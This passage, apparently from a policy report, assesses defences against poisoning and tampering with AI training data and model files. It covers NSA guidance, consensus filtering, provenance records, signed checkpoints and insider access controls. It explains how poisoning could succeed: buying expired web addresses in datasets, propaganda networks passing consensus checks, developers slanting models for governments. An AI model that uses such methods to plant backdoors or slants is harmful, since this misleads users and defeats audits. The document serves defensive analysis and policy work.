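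The NSA guidance works best for datasets that are lists of web addresses. Someone can buy an expired address on the list and replace its content, sometimes for as little as $60 in total. The remedy is a hash, a kind of checksum, of the original content. This doesn't work for text from a general crawl of the web, because nobody has checked an original version. For crawled data, the guidance recommends relying on consensus, such as trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites.

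Checking whether sources agree is a poor defence against state propaganda. The Pravda network's sites copy the same material and Chinese newspapers print the same scripted articles, so both could pass this check more easily than an independent report that appeared once. The NSA guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this does little against a simple backdoor, though clean text about the same subject might still weaken a slant. The guidance calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor".

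**Records of origin** would list every item in the training data, where it came from and who changed it. The NSA guidance recommends a signed database that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. If the database fails its security check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and look for changes. Such a record can prevent an insider from adding unlogged data and lets auditors search the complete training set after they notice something odd, but it can't establish that an article is fair.

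Forethought considers complete, tamper-proof records part of the best available defence and expects audits without them to prove insufficient eventually. It suspects that the leading companies currently rely only on audits of the finished model. Anthropic's auditing game, in which data searches were important, is some indirect evidence that audits need such records. It showed that auditors benefit from having the data, but it didn't test whether an attacker could get around the records.

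**Signed checkpoints** let a buyer who checks the signature detect a swapped file, and the mathematical support for this is strong. A common type of hash has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file produce the same value as the original. The signature doesn't help someone who knowingly downloads an "improved" version from another publisher.

**Limits on who can change a training run** are meant to stop insiders from tampering with it. Under the NSA guidance, whoever revises a dataset signs the revision, which makes it harder to change data anonymously. The guidance presents this as good security practice, not as the result of a trial on AI developers. xAI's explanation that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation shows why companies need such controls, but not how well they work against a determined employee. Senior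 executives may also be able to override the controls.

None of these internal checks would stop a developer that slants its model for a government, because the same company writes the filters, keeps the records and signs the file. The NSA guidance advises buyers to ask for formal certification that a model contains no known compromised data, but such a developer could still provide it. Chinese rules require developers to explain the sources of their training data to inspectors, but those inspectors work for the same government that an outside buyer may worry about. To guard against such a developer, buyers depend mostly on tests by outsiders.

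Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main defences significantly underdeveloped. They want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence staff test the security of developers' systems and private companies try to poison leading models. These exercises could measure how often the checks on full-sized systems fail against attackers who are trying to get past them.
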